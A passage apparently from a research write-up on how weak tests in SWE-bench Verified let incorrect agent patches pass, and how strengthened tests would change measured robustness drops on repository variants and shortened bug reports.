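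A manual inspection found 53 tasks whose new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the gold patch, and the team corrected those tests. Leaving those tasks out still gives 206 strengthened tasks and 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. SWE-bench Verified's own tests accept some incorrect patches, and OpenAI's audit had found that they also reject some correct solutions.

Whether tests catch a wrong solution also depends on the kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder near-miss on SWE-bench Verified by deleting one added line from the gold patch, and they found that the original tests rejected it on every task they kept. Tests can therefore catch simple damage like this and still pass the mistakes that capable agents make.

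For variants, the main effect is to make a real loss of robustness look too small. If the strengthened tests are right, the top agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, but the original tests wrongly passed it on 16.6% of all tasks, so b is about 0.44 for this agent. If the same rate held on the variants, a true loss of ten points would appear as 5.6. Mahmud's team measured a drop of about two points after transforming whole repositories. The true drop could be larger, although the tasks and agents were different.

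Their sampler keeps the names of functions and classes, so the strengthened tests should mostly run on its variants without changes. SchrodingerRepo can also use them, because it runs the tests on the original repository. Comparing the drop under the old and strengthened tests would show how much of it the old tests missed.

Shortened bug reports are a harder case, because replacing the tests with stronger ones could lower b and raise a at the same time. A vague request probably leads to more incomplete fixes, which are among the most common errors that weak tests let through. But stronger tests also check more behaviour, and a shortened report specifies less of it. In the password example, an agent would have to infer from the surrounding code that a password might be a number. Before using stronger tests on RealSWE, someone should write patches that do everything the shortened request asks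 but differ from the gold patch, and check that these patches pass.
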